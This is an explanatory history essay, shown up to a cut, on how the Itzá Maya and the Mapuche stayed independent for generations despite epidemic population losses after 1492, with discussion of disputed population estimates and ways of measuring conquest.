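# Indigenous Resistance That Lasted Centuries Despite Epidemic Losses

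## What is puzzling about resistance that outlasted the epidemics?

European colonisation of the Americas after 1492 brought Old World diseases to people who had never been exposed to them. Over the next century or so the Indigenous population fell steeply, by about nine-tenths on one widely cited estimate. Spain overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires during the first epidemics. Other nations caught the same diseases but continued to govern themselves for generations. The Itzá Maya kept a kingdom around a lake in what is now northern Guatemala until 1697. The Mapuche of southern Chile still ruled most of the Araucanía, their heartland south of the Biobío River, in the middle of the nineteenth century. Three peoples further north were major powers long after their first epidemics: the Haudenosaunee (or Iroquois), a league of five and later six nations in what is now New York State; the Comanches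 of the southern Plains; and the Lakotas, the western branch of the Sioux, on the northern Plains.

Independence in these histories means a people's power to govern itself and keep outsiders from ruling its land. It does not require isolation. All five peoples dealt with Europeans, and Mapuche leaders met Spanish officials at formal treaty talks called parlamentos.

### The diseases and how they killed

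*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) lists smallpox, measles, influenza and bubonic plague among the diseases that crossed the Atlantic with settlers and enslaved Africans. Malaria, diphtheria, typhus and cholera came later. The paper traces most of these diseases to Eurasian farm animals. The Americas had few domesticated animals, which would explain why so little disease travelled the other way.

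Smallpox has the best-known route. A medical review, *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, dates its first appearance to 1507 on Hispaniola, the island now shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic. A second outbreak there in 1517 killed about a third of the Indigenous population. The disease reached Cuba in 1518, Puerto Rico in 1519 and the Mexican mainland in 1520. The earliest dates are uncertain. Koch and colleagues date a first disease outbreak on Hispaniola to 1497, and American Indian magazine mentions an argument that the first deadly Caribbean epidemic was influenza.

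In 1976 the historian Alfred Crosby popularized the term "virgin-soil epidemic" for an outbreak among people who have never had the disease, so that almost all age groups fall ill together. Most adults in a European town had survived smallpox as children and could look after the sick, but in a virgin-soil epidemic hardly anyone is well enough to do so. William Bradford, a leader of the Plymouth colony, described such an outbreak around 1630 in a community on the upper Connecticut River, where people could not make a fire, fetch water or bury the dead. He thought 950 of 1,000 had died. Crosby pointed out that a village too sick to plant or harvest would go hungry months after the fever passed.

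A single epidemic seldom killed nine people in ten. Koch and colleagues put mortality from the 1520 smallpox epidemic in Mexico at 30 to 50 per cent, about the same as their figure for the Black Death in Europe. The Americas differed in how many diseases struck and how closely they followed one another, since surviving one disease, such as influenza, gave no protection against another, such as smallpox. If eight new diseases arrived in turn and each killed 30 per cent of those still alive, a little under 6 per cent of the original population would remain (0.7⁸).

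Disease was only one cause of depopulation, the fall of a people's numbers over decades. War, enslavement, hunger, flight and fewer births also contributed. Scholars dispute how much of the decline resulted from inherited or acquired susceptibility to disease, and David S. Jones (2003) argues in *Virgin Soils Revisited* that the exact contribution is probably unknowable.

### How many people there were, and how many were left

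Nobody counted the population of the Americas in 1492, and scholars have disagreed about it for a century. Smith (2019) traces the early estimates in *Counting the Dead*. Paul Rivet and Karl Sapper each proposed 40 to 50 million in 1924, then cut their figures to about 15.5 million and 31 million respectively. Alfred Kroeber estimated only 8.4 million in 1939. Woodrow Borah proposed more than 100 million in 1964, and Henry Dobyns proposed 90 to 112.5 million in 1966. William Denevan gave a range of 43 to 72 million in 1976.

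Much of the gap comes from differing assumptions about how many people had died before colonial officials made their counts. Most methods start from a count made after the epidemics had begun and work backwards. If a fraction d of the people had died by then, the original population is the later count divided by (1 − d). Low estimators such as Kroeber made little or no allowance for earlier deaths. McGraw Hill's *The American Population before Columbus* explains that Dobyns took d to be 95 per cent and so multiplied later figures by 20. Had he taken 90 per cent, he would have multiplied by 10 and halved his total. Nobody should cite his 95 per cent as a result of the calculation, because he assumed it at the start.

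Koch and colleagues did not choose between the rival methods. They gathered 119 published regional estimates, made no judgement of their quality, and added them together in every possible combination. The middle of the resulting distribution is 60.5 million, and half of the combinations fall between 44.8 and 78.2 million. For 1600 they took the median of five published figures, 6 million, which gives a loss of 90 per cent. They also worked out what other scholars' totals for 1492 would imply if 6 million people remained in 1600:

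| Who holds the estimate | Population in 1492 | Implied loss by 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Kroeber (1939) | 8.4 million | 29% |
| Rosenblat (1954) | about 13 million | 55% |
| Denevan (1992) | 54 million | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues (2019) | 60.5 million | 90% |
| Dobyns (1966) | 90–112.5 million | 94% |

In *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025), an essay on his blog Book and Sword, the historian Sean Manning criticizes combining the estimates and says the total is uncertain within a factor of 20. He notes that later counts set a minimum for these guesses but nothing sets a maximum, so any average will lean high. In Amazonia, he adds, the high and low figures reflect two different theories of how people lived, and a number halfway between them is more likely to be wrong than either. Combining the estimates also treats errors in different regions as unrelated, but a scholar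 who assumes too high a death rate in Mexico will probably assume it in Peru as well. If so, the real uncertainty is wider than the published range.

Local evidence is firmer in places. For central Mexico, Koch and colleagues cite about 2.7 million people at the first full count, in 1568, and a low of 1.5 million in 1650. That is a fall of more than two-fifths, and it does not depend on any estimate of the population when the Spaniards landed. They also report that the Maya of Guatemala lost between 62 and 79 per cent within thirty years of contact, while some districts of coastal Peru lost only about 10 per cent at first, so a hemispheric average is a poor guide to any one nation's losses.

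In some places, the Indigenous population had peaked before 1492. A study of tens of thousands of radiocarbon dates, reported in Science (2025), found that North America's population peaked around 1150 and fell by at least 30 per cent by 1500. Populations in the Great Lakes, New England, California and the Pacific Northwest grew over the same centuries, according to Archaeology's *Making History* (2025), probably because people moved there from regions of drought and war.

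The size of the loss matters more to the puzzle of long resistance than the exact total. Every estimate in the table except Kroeber's implies that the hemisphere had lost more than half its people by 1600.

### The expectation

If one side loses most of its people and the other does not, we would expect the second side to rule soon. Testing this requires a definition of "soon", and fifty years, or about two generations, is a generous one.

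Versions of this idea are common in serious history, and David S. Jones collects several in order to dispute them. Karen Kupperman attributes the Indians' early defeats to European diseases rather than technology. Another writer held that the microbes "acquired an inevitable momentum that quickly made human motivation all but irrelevant".

Epidemics could reasonably have been expected to end resistance. A nation that lost half its adults in a season lost soldiers, farmers and experienced leaders together, while the invaders could bring in more people by sea. Manning recalls an argument by the historian Jeremy Black that early colonies survived mainly because another boatload of men could land after the last had died of hunger, disease or fighting. A nation of a thousand people had no such reserve, so losing a hundred was a disaster.

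Still, the expectation assumes that a nation could not replace the people it lost, when some nations took in large numbers of outsiders. Historians use "coalescence" for survivors of several shattered communities joining to form or enlarge a nation. The Haudenosaunee also fought what scholars call mourning wars, raids to take captives who would replace the dead. The expectation also assumes that a lead in resisting disease brings a lead in everything else. Europeans clearly held a one-domain advantage, a very large lead in one kind of power without a matching lead in the others. That falls well short of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination.

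### Three measures of dominance

"Rule" is a vague word, and much of the disagreement about how quickly Europeans came to dominate the Americas arises because writers measure different things. Three of them can be checked separately:

- whether the invaders won their battles
- whether they had effective control of land and people
- the date after which nobody could realistically have expelled them.

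Battles are the easiest events to date, but they are also the easiest to misread. Spanish victories often owed much to Indigenous auxiliaries, the soldiers, porters and guides who served on a colonial side as allies or under compulsion. A victory may therefore reflect rivalries between Indigenous nations as much as Spanish strength. It can also settle very little, because many of these peoples were decentralised polities, in which towns, bands or lineages each decided on war and peace, and no single ruler existed whose capture would end resistance.

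Effective control is the power to tax, command labour, settle and enforce law in a territory, as opposed to claiming it on a map. It leaves traces in tribute rolls, court cases, land titles and farms. In Spanish America the usual sign is a working encomienda, a grant to a colonist of the labour or tribute of named Indigenous communities. The grant alone doesn't show control, because the Crown could grant the labour of people whom no Spaniard could force to work. Effective control is the measure closest to what most people mean by conquest, and a people loses its independence when it comes under that control.

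No document records when expelling the colonists became unrealistic, so historians have to infer it from the number of settlers, how easily they could be supplied by sea, and how near the largest Indigenous offensives came to destroying the colony. That point can come long before the colonists control the whole territory. By the later sixteenth century no Maya army was likely to drive Spain out of Yucatán, yet the Itzá capital, a few hundred kilometres to the south, stayed free for more than a hundred years. Because a colony can be permanent on the coast and powerless inland, the date a writer gives for the conquest depends heavily on which area they look at.

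### Five peoples and their dates

The table gives the main dates for the five peoples. A question mark means the date is uncertain or depends on a definition.

| People | First known contact | First recorded epidemic | Loss of independence | Years from contact to loss | Years from epidemic to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itzá | 1525 | not known | 1697 | 172 | not known |
| Mapuche | 1536? | mid-1550s? | 1883 | about 347 | about 330 |
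| Haudenosaunee | 1609 | 1634? | 1784? | 175 | about 150 |
| Comanches | 1706? | 1780–81? | 1875 | about 169 | about 95 |
| Lakotas | about 1660? | about 1780? | 1877? | about 217 | almost 100 |

The Itzá resistance has the clearest start and end dates. The archaeologists Rice and Rice date the first Spanish encounter to 1525, when Hernán Cortés passed through the region. Grant Jones (1998), in *The Conquest of the Last Maya Kingdom*, dates the Spanish capture of Nojpeten, the island capital, to 13 March 1697. The date of the first epidemic is uncertain. Jones places one after the Spanish occupation, but smallpox had spread from Mexico into the Yucatán Peninsula in the sixteenth century and may well have reached the Itzá then.

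For the Mapuche, the interval starts in 1536, when they clashed with an expedition that soon turned back. Counting from 1550, when Spain began its sustained invasion, would shorten it by fourteen years. The Chilean campaigns that ended Mapuche independence ran from 1861 to 1883.

The Haudenosaunee end date, 1784, is the year of the Treaty of Fort Stanwix, in which the new United States dictated terms and took land. Many Haudenosaunee hold that their sovereignty never ended. The Comanche count begins when Spanish officials in New Mexico first wrote about them and ends with the surrender of the last free bands. French traders met Sioux people around 1660, though it is unclear whether any of them were Lakotas. The Lakota count ends in 1877, when most of the remaining free bands surrendered and the United States took the Black Hills. Ending it with the massacre at Wounded Knee in 1890 would add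 thirteen years.

Disease often spread ahead of the Europeans who could write about it, so the first recorded epidemic may not have been the first. The intervals in the last column are therefore more likely to be too short than too long, and even the shortest, about 95 years, is nearly twice the expected maximum of fifty.

Those intervals count against the expectation only if the people lost a large share of its population, which a record of one epidemic does not prove, and an invader was trying to rule it. A century of Comanche independence far from any large colony is therefore weaker evidence than a century of Mapuche independence beside a Spanish army.

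The five cases in the table were chosen because they lasted, so they also cannot show how often mass death brings quick conquest. One well-documented people that lost most of its members, faced a determined invader and stayed independent for a century is enough to refute the claim that it always does. To find out how often it does, a historian would need the same dates for every people that faced invasion, including the first, on Hispaniola. A Spanish census of 1508 found 60,000 Indigenous people there, and by 1570 about 22,000 remained in the whole Caribbean, according to an estimate cited by Koch and colleagues.

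## How did the Itzá Maya stay independent until 1697?

In 1525, less than four years after taking the Aztec capital, Hernán Cortés led a large army across Petén, the forested lowland that is now northern Guatemala, on his way to Honduras. At Nojpeten, the Itzá's island capital, he gave the ruler presents, left a wounded horse behind and marched on. The Itzá built a statue of the horse and venerated it. Spanish troops did not take the island until 1697, about a century and a half after Spain set up colonies in Yucatán to the north and Guatemala to the south.

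Almost all the written evidence comes from Spaniards who hoped to convert or conquer the Itzá. The Council of the Indies, which governed Spanish America from Madrid, commissioned the first full history of the conquest from Juan de Villagutierre Soto-Mayor, who published it in 1701. *Spanish men behaving badly in the land of the Itzá Maya* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of Grant Jones's book, notes that the commission biased Villagutierre's history. Jones returned to the Spanish documents to write the first complete account since Villagutierre's, and archaeologists at the lake still work from his reconstruction of Itzá politics.

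### A kingdom on a lake

Nojpeten stood on an island in Lake Petén Itzá. The lake is about 32 kilometres long and 5 wide, the largest in a chain of fourteen. According to tradition, the Itzá founded Nojpeten in the 1440s, after the rival Xiu drove them out of Mayapan, a city in northern Yucatán. About 2,000 people lived there in some 200 houses, around a centre of whitewashed temples and noble residences. Most Itzá lived in towns along the lakeshore, and Spanish visitors wrote little about them.

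*Arqueología histórica en la región de los lagos de Petén* (Pugh, Sánchez and colleagues 2012) summarizes Jones's reconstruction of the Itzá government. Two cousins held the highest offices, Ajaw Kan Ek' as political ruler and Aj K'in Kan Ek' as high priest. They ruled four provinces, one for each cardinal direction, and each province had a senior and a junior governor, known as b'atab's. Thirteen other officials represented various towns, and together with the rulers and governors they formed a council of 23. Historians disagree about how firmly Kan Ek' controlled the provinces, and he could not count on all of them in a crisis.

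The Itzá also had enemies close by. The Kowoj, the second power of the region, lived around the smaller lakes to the east and north-east. They too traced their ancestors to Mayapan, and they built groups of temples much like those there. Pugh and colleagues distinguish the two peoples by their pottery, since the Itzá used Paxcamán ware and the Kowoj used Topoxté ware. The Yalain, east of the lake, were allied with the Itzá through marriages between leading families. The Itzá apparently dominated the Mopan to the south, and they fought the Chinamita continually. Between 1525 and 1697 the Itzá extended their territory until they controlled or influenced much of Petén and parts of Belize. Pugh and colleagues interpret this expansion as an effort to keep the Spaniards away.

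Political division among the Maya helps explain why Spain had to conquer them piece by piece, but not why the Itzá were conquered last. *The Last Maya Kingdom* (Learn, 2026), a report in Archaeology magazine, contrasts the Itzá's nearly two centuries of resistance with the two years in which Spain and its Indigenous allies took the Aztec capital. It attributes the slower conquest of the Maya partly to the fact that no single state had ever ruled them. But northern Yucatán was also divided among many small kingdoms, and Spain imposed its rule there by 1546. The Itzá had a king and a capital that an enemy could capture, which made them, if anything, a more conventional target.

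### Forest, distance and little to seize

Spain's conquest of Yucatán began in 1527 and took almost twenty years. The Spanish founded Mérida in 1542, and in 1544 Melchor and Alonso Pacheco founded Bacalar as a base for ruling what is now northern Belize. Yucatán's lack of resources spared the Maya there the heavy colonial control that Spain imposed on central Mexico, according to *On the Fringes of Conquest* (Graham, Pendergast and Jones, 1989). Petén looked even less rewarding. It had no known gold or silver, according to *The Itza* (2016), by the pseudonymous history blogger Beach Combing.

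The lake was hard to reach. Low ground turns into swamp during the rainy season, which lasts from June to December. Cortés nearly died on his overland march, but he got through, and Spain conquered other Maya who lived in forest, so terrain alone could not have kept the Itzá free. The terrain made an expedition expensive, and the region offered little to repay the cost.

For most of the sixteenth century, the Spanish hardly tried to conquer or convert the Itzá. The friar Pedro Lorenzo passed near the western shore of Lake Petén Itzá in 1580. The next serious attempts came in 1618 and 1619, when Franciscan missionaries from Mérida visited Nojpeten, the Itzá capital. The king, Kan Ek', received them politely but told them that the time prophesied for the Itzá to become Christians had not yet come. One of the friars smashed the statue of Cortés's horse, and the Itzá eventually expelled the mission.

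Captain Francisco de Mirones set out from Yucatán in 1622 with soldiers and the Franciscan Diego Delgado. Delgado went ahead to Nojpeten with a small Spanish escort and a party of Christian Maya, and the Itzá killed them all. Early in 1624 Maya attackers killed Mirones and his men at Sakalum, a settlement on the route south. Spain sent no other army towards Nojpeten for about seventy years.

Spain made sustained efforts to bring the Itzá under its rule only in two short periods, 1618 to 1624 and 1695 to 1697, so the figure of 172 years exaggerates how hard it tried. From 1624 to 1695, the main threat to the Itzá was that Spain would extend its control through the smaller Maya communities between its colonies and the lake.

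### Tipu and the buffer zone

Jones, quoted by Beach Combing, says the Itzá responded to that threat by keeping a wide buffer zone around their kingdom. They did this by punishing frontier communities that accepted Spaniards and then drawing those communities into an alliance against the colonies. The killing of Delgado's Maya companions in the 1620s fits this account, since many of them came from Tipu, a town in what is now western Belize that had given the missionaries a base.

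Tipu is also the best example of how weak Spanish rule was on the frontier. The Pachecos had conquered the area in 1544 with massacres and, reportedly, war dogs. Many survivors fled south and west. Spanish holders of encomiendas then demanded cacao, money and labour, often well above the legal limits. When Maya communities rebelled in 1567 and 1568, the Spaniards used Tipu as a base against them and resettled people there from remote villages. They probably laid out its plaza at the same time.

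However, few if any Spaniards lived there. Archaeologists have excavated more than 550 burials in Tipu's cemetery and about 300 at Lamanai, a town further north, and none is Spanish. Graham and colleagues conclude that many Maya cooperated in running the two towns and their churches for the colonial authorities. Spain could take tribute from such places, but it depended on local people to keep order and had nobody there if they stopped cooperating.

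In 1638, a widespread rebellion drove the Spaniards out of most of Belize until 1695. Franciscans who returned in 1641 to try to reverse it found the church at Lamanai burned and the townspeople allied with the rebels at Tipu. Tipu, which had been a colonial outpost on the eastern approach to the Itzá kingdom, took in refugees from other rebel towns, drew closer to the Itzá, and became part of the kingdom's buffer zone.

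At Tipu, the rebels built a platform of older Maya design inside the church but went on burying their dead by Christian custom in the cemetery outside. Graham and colleagues suggest that they saw themselves as more anti-Spanish than anti-Christian. If so, converting a town did not make it loyal to Spain, and the Itzá could win allies among baptized Maya who wanted to escape tribute.

Refugees from Yucatán also strengthened the frontier. They began fleeing into the southern forests soon after the conquest and continued for generations. *Cholti-Lacandon (Chiapas) and Petén-Ytzá Agriculture, Settlement Pattern and Population* (Hellmuth 1977) dates one movement of Yucatec-speaking Maya into lowland Chiapas, west of Petén, to about 1630–1730. Some refugees settled around Lake Petén Itzá, bringing labour and knowledge of how the Spaniards fought and governed. The colony lost workers and tribute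 payers as people fled, which gave officials in Mérida a growing reason to close the frontier.

The Itzá allowed some contact with the Spanish. Emissaries brought iron axes, knives, machetes, cloth, beads and religious objects, and one friar called the Maya desire for European goods insatiable. Learn describes a combination of violent resistance, alliances and diplomacy. Receiving a missionary and then putting off his request was less damaging than a war, and this approach worked for most of the seventeenth century.

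### What is known of epidemics before 1697

The evidence for disease among the Itzá before the Spanish assault is indirect, coming mainly from northern Yucatán and from towns that traded with Petén.

Spanish soldiers on their way from Cuba to Mexico brought an epidemic to Yucatán as early as 1517. It may have been smallpox, but the records are unclear. The Book of Chilam Balam of Chumayel, a Maya chronicle written in the Latin alphabet, places an "eruption of pustules" in a twenty-year period that ended around 1520. The extract that Virginia Tech reproduces also contains wrong Spanish dates, so it is evidence of an early outbreak but not of the exact year. Graham and colleagues report that the peninsula's population may have fallen from at least 800,000, a figure they call conservative, to about 250,000 in the quarter-century before Mérida and Bacalar were established.

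No one counted the dead at Tipu or Lamanai in those years. Graham and colleagues have little doubt that both lost many people early, because disease could have reached them through their old trading links with the north. By 1582 the towns under Bacalar held fewer than 1,000 people, though an unknown number lived beyond Spanish reach in the forest.

The same reasoning applies to the Itzá, who traded with Tipu and took in people from Yucatán. It would be surprising if they had avoided smallpox for 172 years, but how many it killed is less clear. They may have suffered a disaster in the sixteenth century and then recovered, partly by absorbing refugees, or they may have escaped the worst outbreaks because the population of Petén was spread across a large forest. The size of the population in 1697 is consistent with either possibility.

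Beach Combing prefers a version of the first explanation, in which the Itzá had their epidemics without facing a Spanish army at the same time. This gave them time, which the Aztecs and Incas lacked, to study the Spaniards and work out how to deal with them. The argument is plausible, but the blog cites no record of an epidemic at the lake. The Itzá's independence is well documented, but their losses before the conquest are not, so they are a weaker example than their dates suggest of a people that lost most of its members and stayed free.

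### The road and the governor

The frontier had lasted through several generations of Spanish officials when, in 1692, Martín de Ursúa proposed to the Crown that he build a road from Mérida to Guatemala and settle the independent Maya along its route in towns under colonial rule. He became acting governor of Yucatán at the end of 1694 and continued the project even after the regular governor returned to office early in 1696.

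He could expect high office if he finished the conquest of the Maya, and this was part of his motive. The Spanish Crown had long rewarded private conquerors with revenue and authority in the lands they took. British privateers also sheltered along the coast of Belize and attacked Spanish ships, so a road between the two colonies would be useful even if the forest along it held no treasure.

The road, called the Camino Real, ran south through the territory of the Kejache, the Itzá's northern neighbours. It let Ursúa bring up food, reinforcements and artillery, which earlier expeditions had struggled to do. It was also so costly that Jones devotes a chapter to its costs.

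Another expedition tried to reach the lake from Guatemala in 1695. For the first time since Cortés, people prepared to keep coming back were pressing the Itzá from two sides.

### A divided court

Both sides tried to avoid a battle. Tipu sent representatives to Mérida in 1695, and in December of that year a nephew of Kan Ek' arrived there with what the Spaniards took to be an offer of submission. The Franciscan Andrés de Avendaño travelled to Nojpeten in January 1696 to arrange it.

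Avendaño used the Maya calendar to argue for conversion. The Itzá measured history in k'atuns, periods of twenty 360-day years, and thirteen of them made a cycle of about 256 solar years. The k'atun called 8 Ajaw was the most important in their prophecies. One had begun around 1441, about when their ancestors lost their place at Mayapan. Avendaño urged the Itzá to accept the next one, due in 1697, as the time to convert.

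The prophecy probably made it easier for some of the Itzá to argue for negotiation, but it did not persuade the kingdom to give up. In 1696, the ruling council and Kan Ek' rejected a peaceful surrender, and Itzá warriors fought the Spanish parties that approached the lake. These events are evidence against the view that the Itzá fell because they believed they were fated to.

Avendaño also saw how divided the region was. The Kowoj had recently attacked Nojpeten, burning nine temples and destroying many houses, and the Itzá had rebuilt the temples. On his way to Nojpeten, a group of Chak'an Itzá, who held the northern province, stole the diplomatic gifts he was carrying for Kan Ek'. Jones suggests that they wanted to keep valuable goods from the ruler because they were at war with the central Itzá.

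Proyecto Itza (the Itzá Archaeological Project) is testing a broader explanation for these splits. Its hypothesis is that European goods weakened the central government before the conquest because factions could compete for them and ally with outsiders, including the Spaniards and the Kowoj. From 2013 to 2015, the project excavated a community at Nixtun-Ch'ich', on the western side of the lake, to learn more about the Chak'an Itzá.

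The objects found so far do not settle the matter. At Zacpetén, a Kowoj site, all the European metal came from ritual settings or the refuse of ceremonies, and the occupants had treated it much like their own metalwork. This is consistent with their valuing iron, but it doesn't show that iron divided a government. Excavators at Nixtun-Ch'ich' found an iron knife and seven glass beads of a type made between 1650 and 1700. These were near a house that probably belonged to a mission founded in 1702, so they may have arrived after the kingdom fell. Pugh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows exactly how the Maya used such objects.

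The written evidence for division among the Itzá is stronger, even though it comes from Spaniards who had an interest in finding allies. In 1697 Ursúa attacked from the shore at Nixtun-Ch'ich', in the province of the faction that was at war with Nojpeten.

### The assault of 13 March 1697

Ursúa reached the western shore in February 1697 with 235 Spanish soldiers and 120 Indigenous labourers. His men gave axes, machetes, knives and salt to Itzá men, and jewellery and belts to the women, hoping the gifts would still bring conversion. Meanwhile they assembled a galeota, a large oar-driven war galley armed with cannon.

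The galley removed the island's main protection by letting the Spaniards bombard Nojpeten before they landed. Attackers in canoes would have had to paddle across open water under arrow fire from defenders who knew the lake. The island also had defensive walls on its low ground, and the Itzá fought with bows, flint-tipped spears and obsidian-edged wooden swords, which were dangerous at close range.

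Kan Ek' did not come to a meeting in the Spanish camp, and on the morning of 13 March Ursúa crossed the lake in the galley with just over a hundred men. Spanish gunfire killed many defenders, and the rest abandoned the island. The Spaniards occupied it the same day and began destroying the religious images in its temples. They later left the garrison more than fifty muskets and over a dozen small artillery pieces.

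Disease had not emptied the kingdom before the conquest. Jones's survey chapter *The Lowland Mayas, from the Conquest to the Present* estimates that about 60,000 Maya were living around the lake when the island fell, including many refugees from elsewhere. If that is roughly right, Ursúa had one soldier for every 255 people in the region. He succeeded because he could bring artillery across the water to the capital of a divided country, and most of those 60,000 never took part in the battle.

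### The collapse after the conquest

Jones estimates that 88 per cent of the inhabitants died in the first decade of colonial rule, which would leave about 7,200 people in 1707. Disease killed most of them, and fighting between Maya groups and against Spanish expeditions killed others.

That supports the claim that the worst collapse came after the conquest. Spreading each known loss evenly over its years gives a rough comparison:

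| Place and period | Start | End | Total loss | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucatán, 1517–42 | 800,000 | 250,000 | 69% | 4.5% |
| Lake Petén Itzá, 1697–1707 | 60,000 | 7,200 | 88% | 19% |
| San Bernabé mission, 1712–42 | 126 | about 38 | 70% | 4% |

The claim could still be wrong if the Itzá had suffered an equally large loss that no Spaniard recorded. The lake region would have needed half a million inhabitants for an earlier fall of 88 per cent to leave 60,000. That is more than 60 per cent of the conservative population figure for all Yucatán. If half of the 60,000 were refugees or their descendants, the starting figure drops to 250,000, which is still very large for one group of lakes in the forest. But an earlier loss on the scale of Yucatán's is easy to imagine, and it could have killed more people in total because the population was larger then.

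The 88 per cent figure is uncertain because the 60,000 is an estimate with no census behind it, and people who fled into the forest were hard to distinguish from the dead. If the true population in 1697 was only 30,000, or if the Spaniards missed half of the survivors, the loss would be 76 per cent. With both errors together it would be 52 per cent, which is still more than half the population within ten years.

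In Yucatán, most of the recorded population loss came before Spain had firm control, while at the lake it came afterwards. New diseases might have reached the Itzá eventually without a conquest, but the occupation brought soldiers, war and forced resettlement at the same time, and people the Spaniards had moved away from their fields were less likely to survive an epidemic.

Hellmuth writes that warfare, disease and forced labour also destroyed the neighbouring Cholti-Lacandon of lowland Chiapas. In earlier campaigns, Spanish soldiers had burned their maize fields and storage bins and cut down their cacao trees. Between 1695 and 1712 the Spaniards moved the few survivors to the Guatemalan highlands, where they died. In 1707 the Spaniards also moved the people of Tipu to the shores of Lake Petén Itzá, ending the town that had helped guard the Itzá kingdom's eastern side.

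### Ruling what was left

The Spaniards took the capital but did not gain effective control of the surrounding country. Jones describes years of further struggle, during which Spaniards from Yucatán and Guatemala forced thousands of Maya into mission towns. In 1704 the Maya rebelled and nearly recaptured Nojpeten.

The Spaniards had removed the central rulers but kept the b'atab's as community leaders and go-betweens. Some of these men gained standing under colonial rule because they no longer answered to a king. The Kowoj lived alongside the Itzá in the mission towns and soon ceased to be a separate people. Their name survives today only as a surname.

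In 2010, Proyecto Itza's excavators found one of the missions, San Bernabé, on a peninsula just north of the old capital. The church walls were gone, and they identified the site by its graves. Miller Wolf and Pugh (2016), in *The Bioarchaeology of Colonization and Missionization at San Bernabé, Lake Petén Itzá*, studied the remains of 46 people from 33 graves and found evidence of sickness and short lives. The mission had 126 residents in 1712 and lost 70 per cent of them within three decades. Miller Wolf and Pugh suggest epidemics and flight as possible causes, while Pugh and colleagues connect the decline with rising infant mortality. A count in 1766 found about 37 people.

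Even here, much of daily life remained Maya. In *Technologies of Domination at Mission San Bernabé, Petén, Guatemala*, Pugh, Miller Wolf and colleagues (2016) found mostly Maya objects, with Spanish-style goods concentrated in the house of a leading family that probably dealt with the colonizers for the community. They still conclude that the mission subdued its residents.

Maya groups who stayed out of the missions were harder to rule. The Xocmo, who lived in remote forest somewhere east of the Cholti-Lacandon, evaded every Spanish attempt to find them. Nobody knows what became of them, though some of today's Lacandon Maya may be their descendants.

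## How did the Mapuche keep their independence from Spain?

The historian José Bengoa estimates that in the mid-sixteenth century, 705,000 to 900,000 Mapuche lived between the Itata River and Reloncaví Sound, in what is now southern Chile. Spain invaded this region in force in 1550, and the fighting that followed, known as the Arauco War, continued intermittently for more than a century. Between 1598 and 1604 the Spaniards lost nearly all their settlements south of the Biobío River, and they never regained control of the Mapuche heartland.

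Spain pressed the Mapuche much harder than it pressed the Itzá. For most of the seventeenth century it kept a paid army on their border, while epidemics continued to strike the region.

### Population and epidemics

Other estimates are lower than Bengoa's. In *Huincas y Mapuches (1550-1662)*, Zapater (1997) collects estimates of 500,000 to one million for the Indigenous population of all Chile. One is from the historian Sergio Villalobos, who estimates that about 450,000 people lived between the Itata and Toltén rivers and another 120,000 on the mainland further south. His total is 570,000 for roughly the area where Bengoa estimates at least 705,000.

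Scholars also disagree about how these people lived. *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited* (Disi Pavlic, 2017) reports a general consensus that they were semi-nomadic hunter-gatherers. Zapater, working from chronicles and missionaries' dictionaries, describes farmers who grew maize, beans, squash and potatoes and kept llama-like animals in pens. Zapater's description fits a population of half a million much better.

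The chroniclers describe an epidemic in the mid-1550s, during a war. The Spanish captain Pedro de Villagra and his Indigenous auxiliaries had burned houses and crops around the city of Imperial and attacked people with trained dogs. In the spring, a disease broke out, probably typhus, which the Mapuche called chavalongo, or "headache". The chronicler Alonso de Góngora Marmolejo wrote that fewer than 6,000 people remained out of a million, though Zapater takes "a million" to mean a great many. Fewer people died on the coast, where they could eat fish and shellfish, and close to Imperial, where the townspeople gave them food. Hunger therefore probably killed many people who could have survived the fever. Smallpox followed in the 1560s.

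The best later counts cover the people under Spanish rule. In a report of 1594, Miguel de Olavarría put the number of native men around Santiago, the colony's capital, at no more than 4,000, down from over 60,000 when the Spaniards settled there. He blamed overwork and the burden of supplying the war. No official could make such a count among the free Mapuche. Juan Falcón, a friar they had held captive, said in 1614 that more than 20,000 of them could fight, besides many farmers who stayed out of the war. At Zapater's usual ratio of five people to each man, the warriors and their families alone would number over 100,000.

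Disi Pavlic cites Villalobos's estimate that epidemics killed up to 80 per cent of the Mapuche, and Bengoa's that the population fell from a million to fewer than 150,000. Even from Villalobos's lower starting figure of 570,000, a fall to 150,000 would be a loss of 74 per cent. War, enslavement and flight must account for part of the loss, and the share due to disease is unknown.

The Indigenous population may have stopped declining in the free territory before it did in the colony. In 1639 the judges of the high court in Santiago reported that measles and smallpox were killing Indigenous people and slaves who lived among the Spaniards. They said the enemy's numbers were growing because Mapuche men married several wives. The judges wanted more money and soldiers from Spain, so they had reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength. But they are unlikely to have invented the losses on their own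 side, which included many of the colony's Indigenous allies.

### How the Mapuche learned to fight cavalry

The Mapuche were politically decentralised. Their largest permanent unit in 1550 was the levo, a small tribe of 1,500 to 3,000 people with its own territory and chief. Its members met several times a year to trade, arrange marriages, settle disputes and decide on war. If the levo went to war, a man who stayed at home could lose his life and his property. Separate levos joined forces only against an outside threat, as they had against the Incas.

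Pedro de Valdivia, who led the Spanish invasion, exploited this structure by granting whole levos as encomiendas. One chronicler wrote that the Spaniards sent 20,000 people to the gold mines near Concepción. They also took women and children as household servants. The Mapuche had no custom of labour service like the one the Incas had imposed in Peru, and many refused to serve.

Rodrigues argues in *War and space* that the Mapuche's need to keep invaders off their common lands came before forced labour and slavery as a cause of the war. The first battles support this view, because large numbers of Mapuche tried to stop Valdivia from crossing the Biobío in 1550, before he could grant the labour of anyone living on the far side.

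The Mapuche lost their early battles against the Spanish badly. They attacked in huge formations, often on open ground, and had never seen a gun or a cavalry charge. Some took the Spanish for Incas and called their horses "sheep of the Incas". Outside Concepción, fifty horsemen broke the leading Mapuche squadron, and the other squadrons fled with it. By 1553 Spain had five cities and three forts in Mapuche country.

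Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had worked as Valdivia's groom, changed how his people fought. He told the chiefs that Christians and their horses were mortal, and that the horses tired in hot weather. In December 1553, on a bare hill at Tucapel, he sent in his squadrons one after another, so that fresh men replaced those who had been fighting while Valdivia had to use the same few horses throughout. The Mapuche killed Valdivia and all of his roughly fifty Spaniards.

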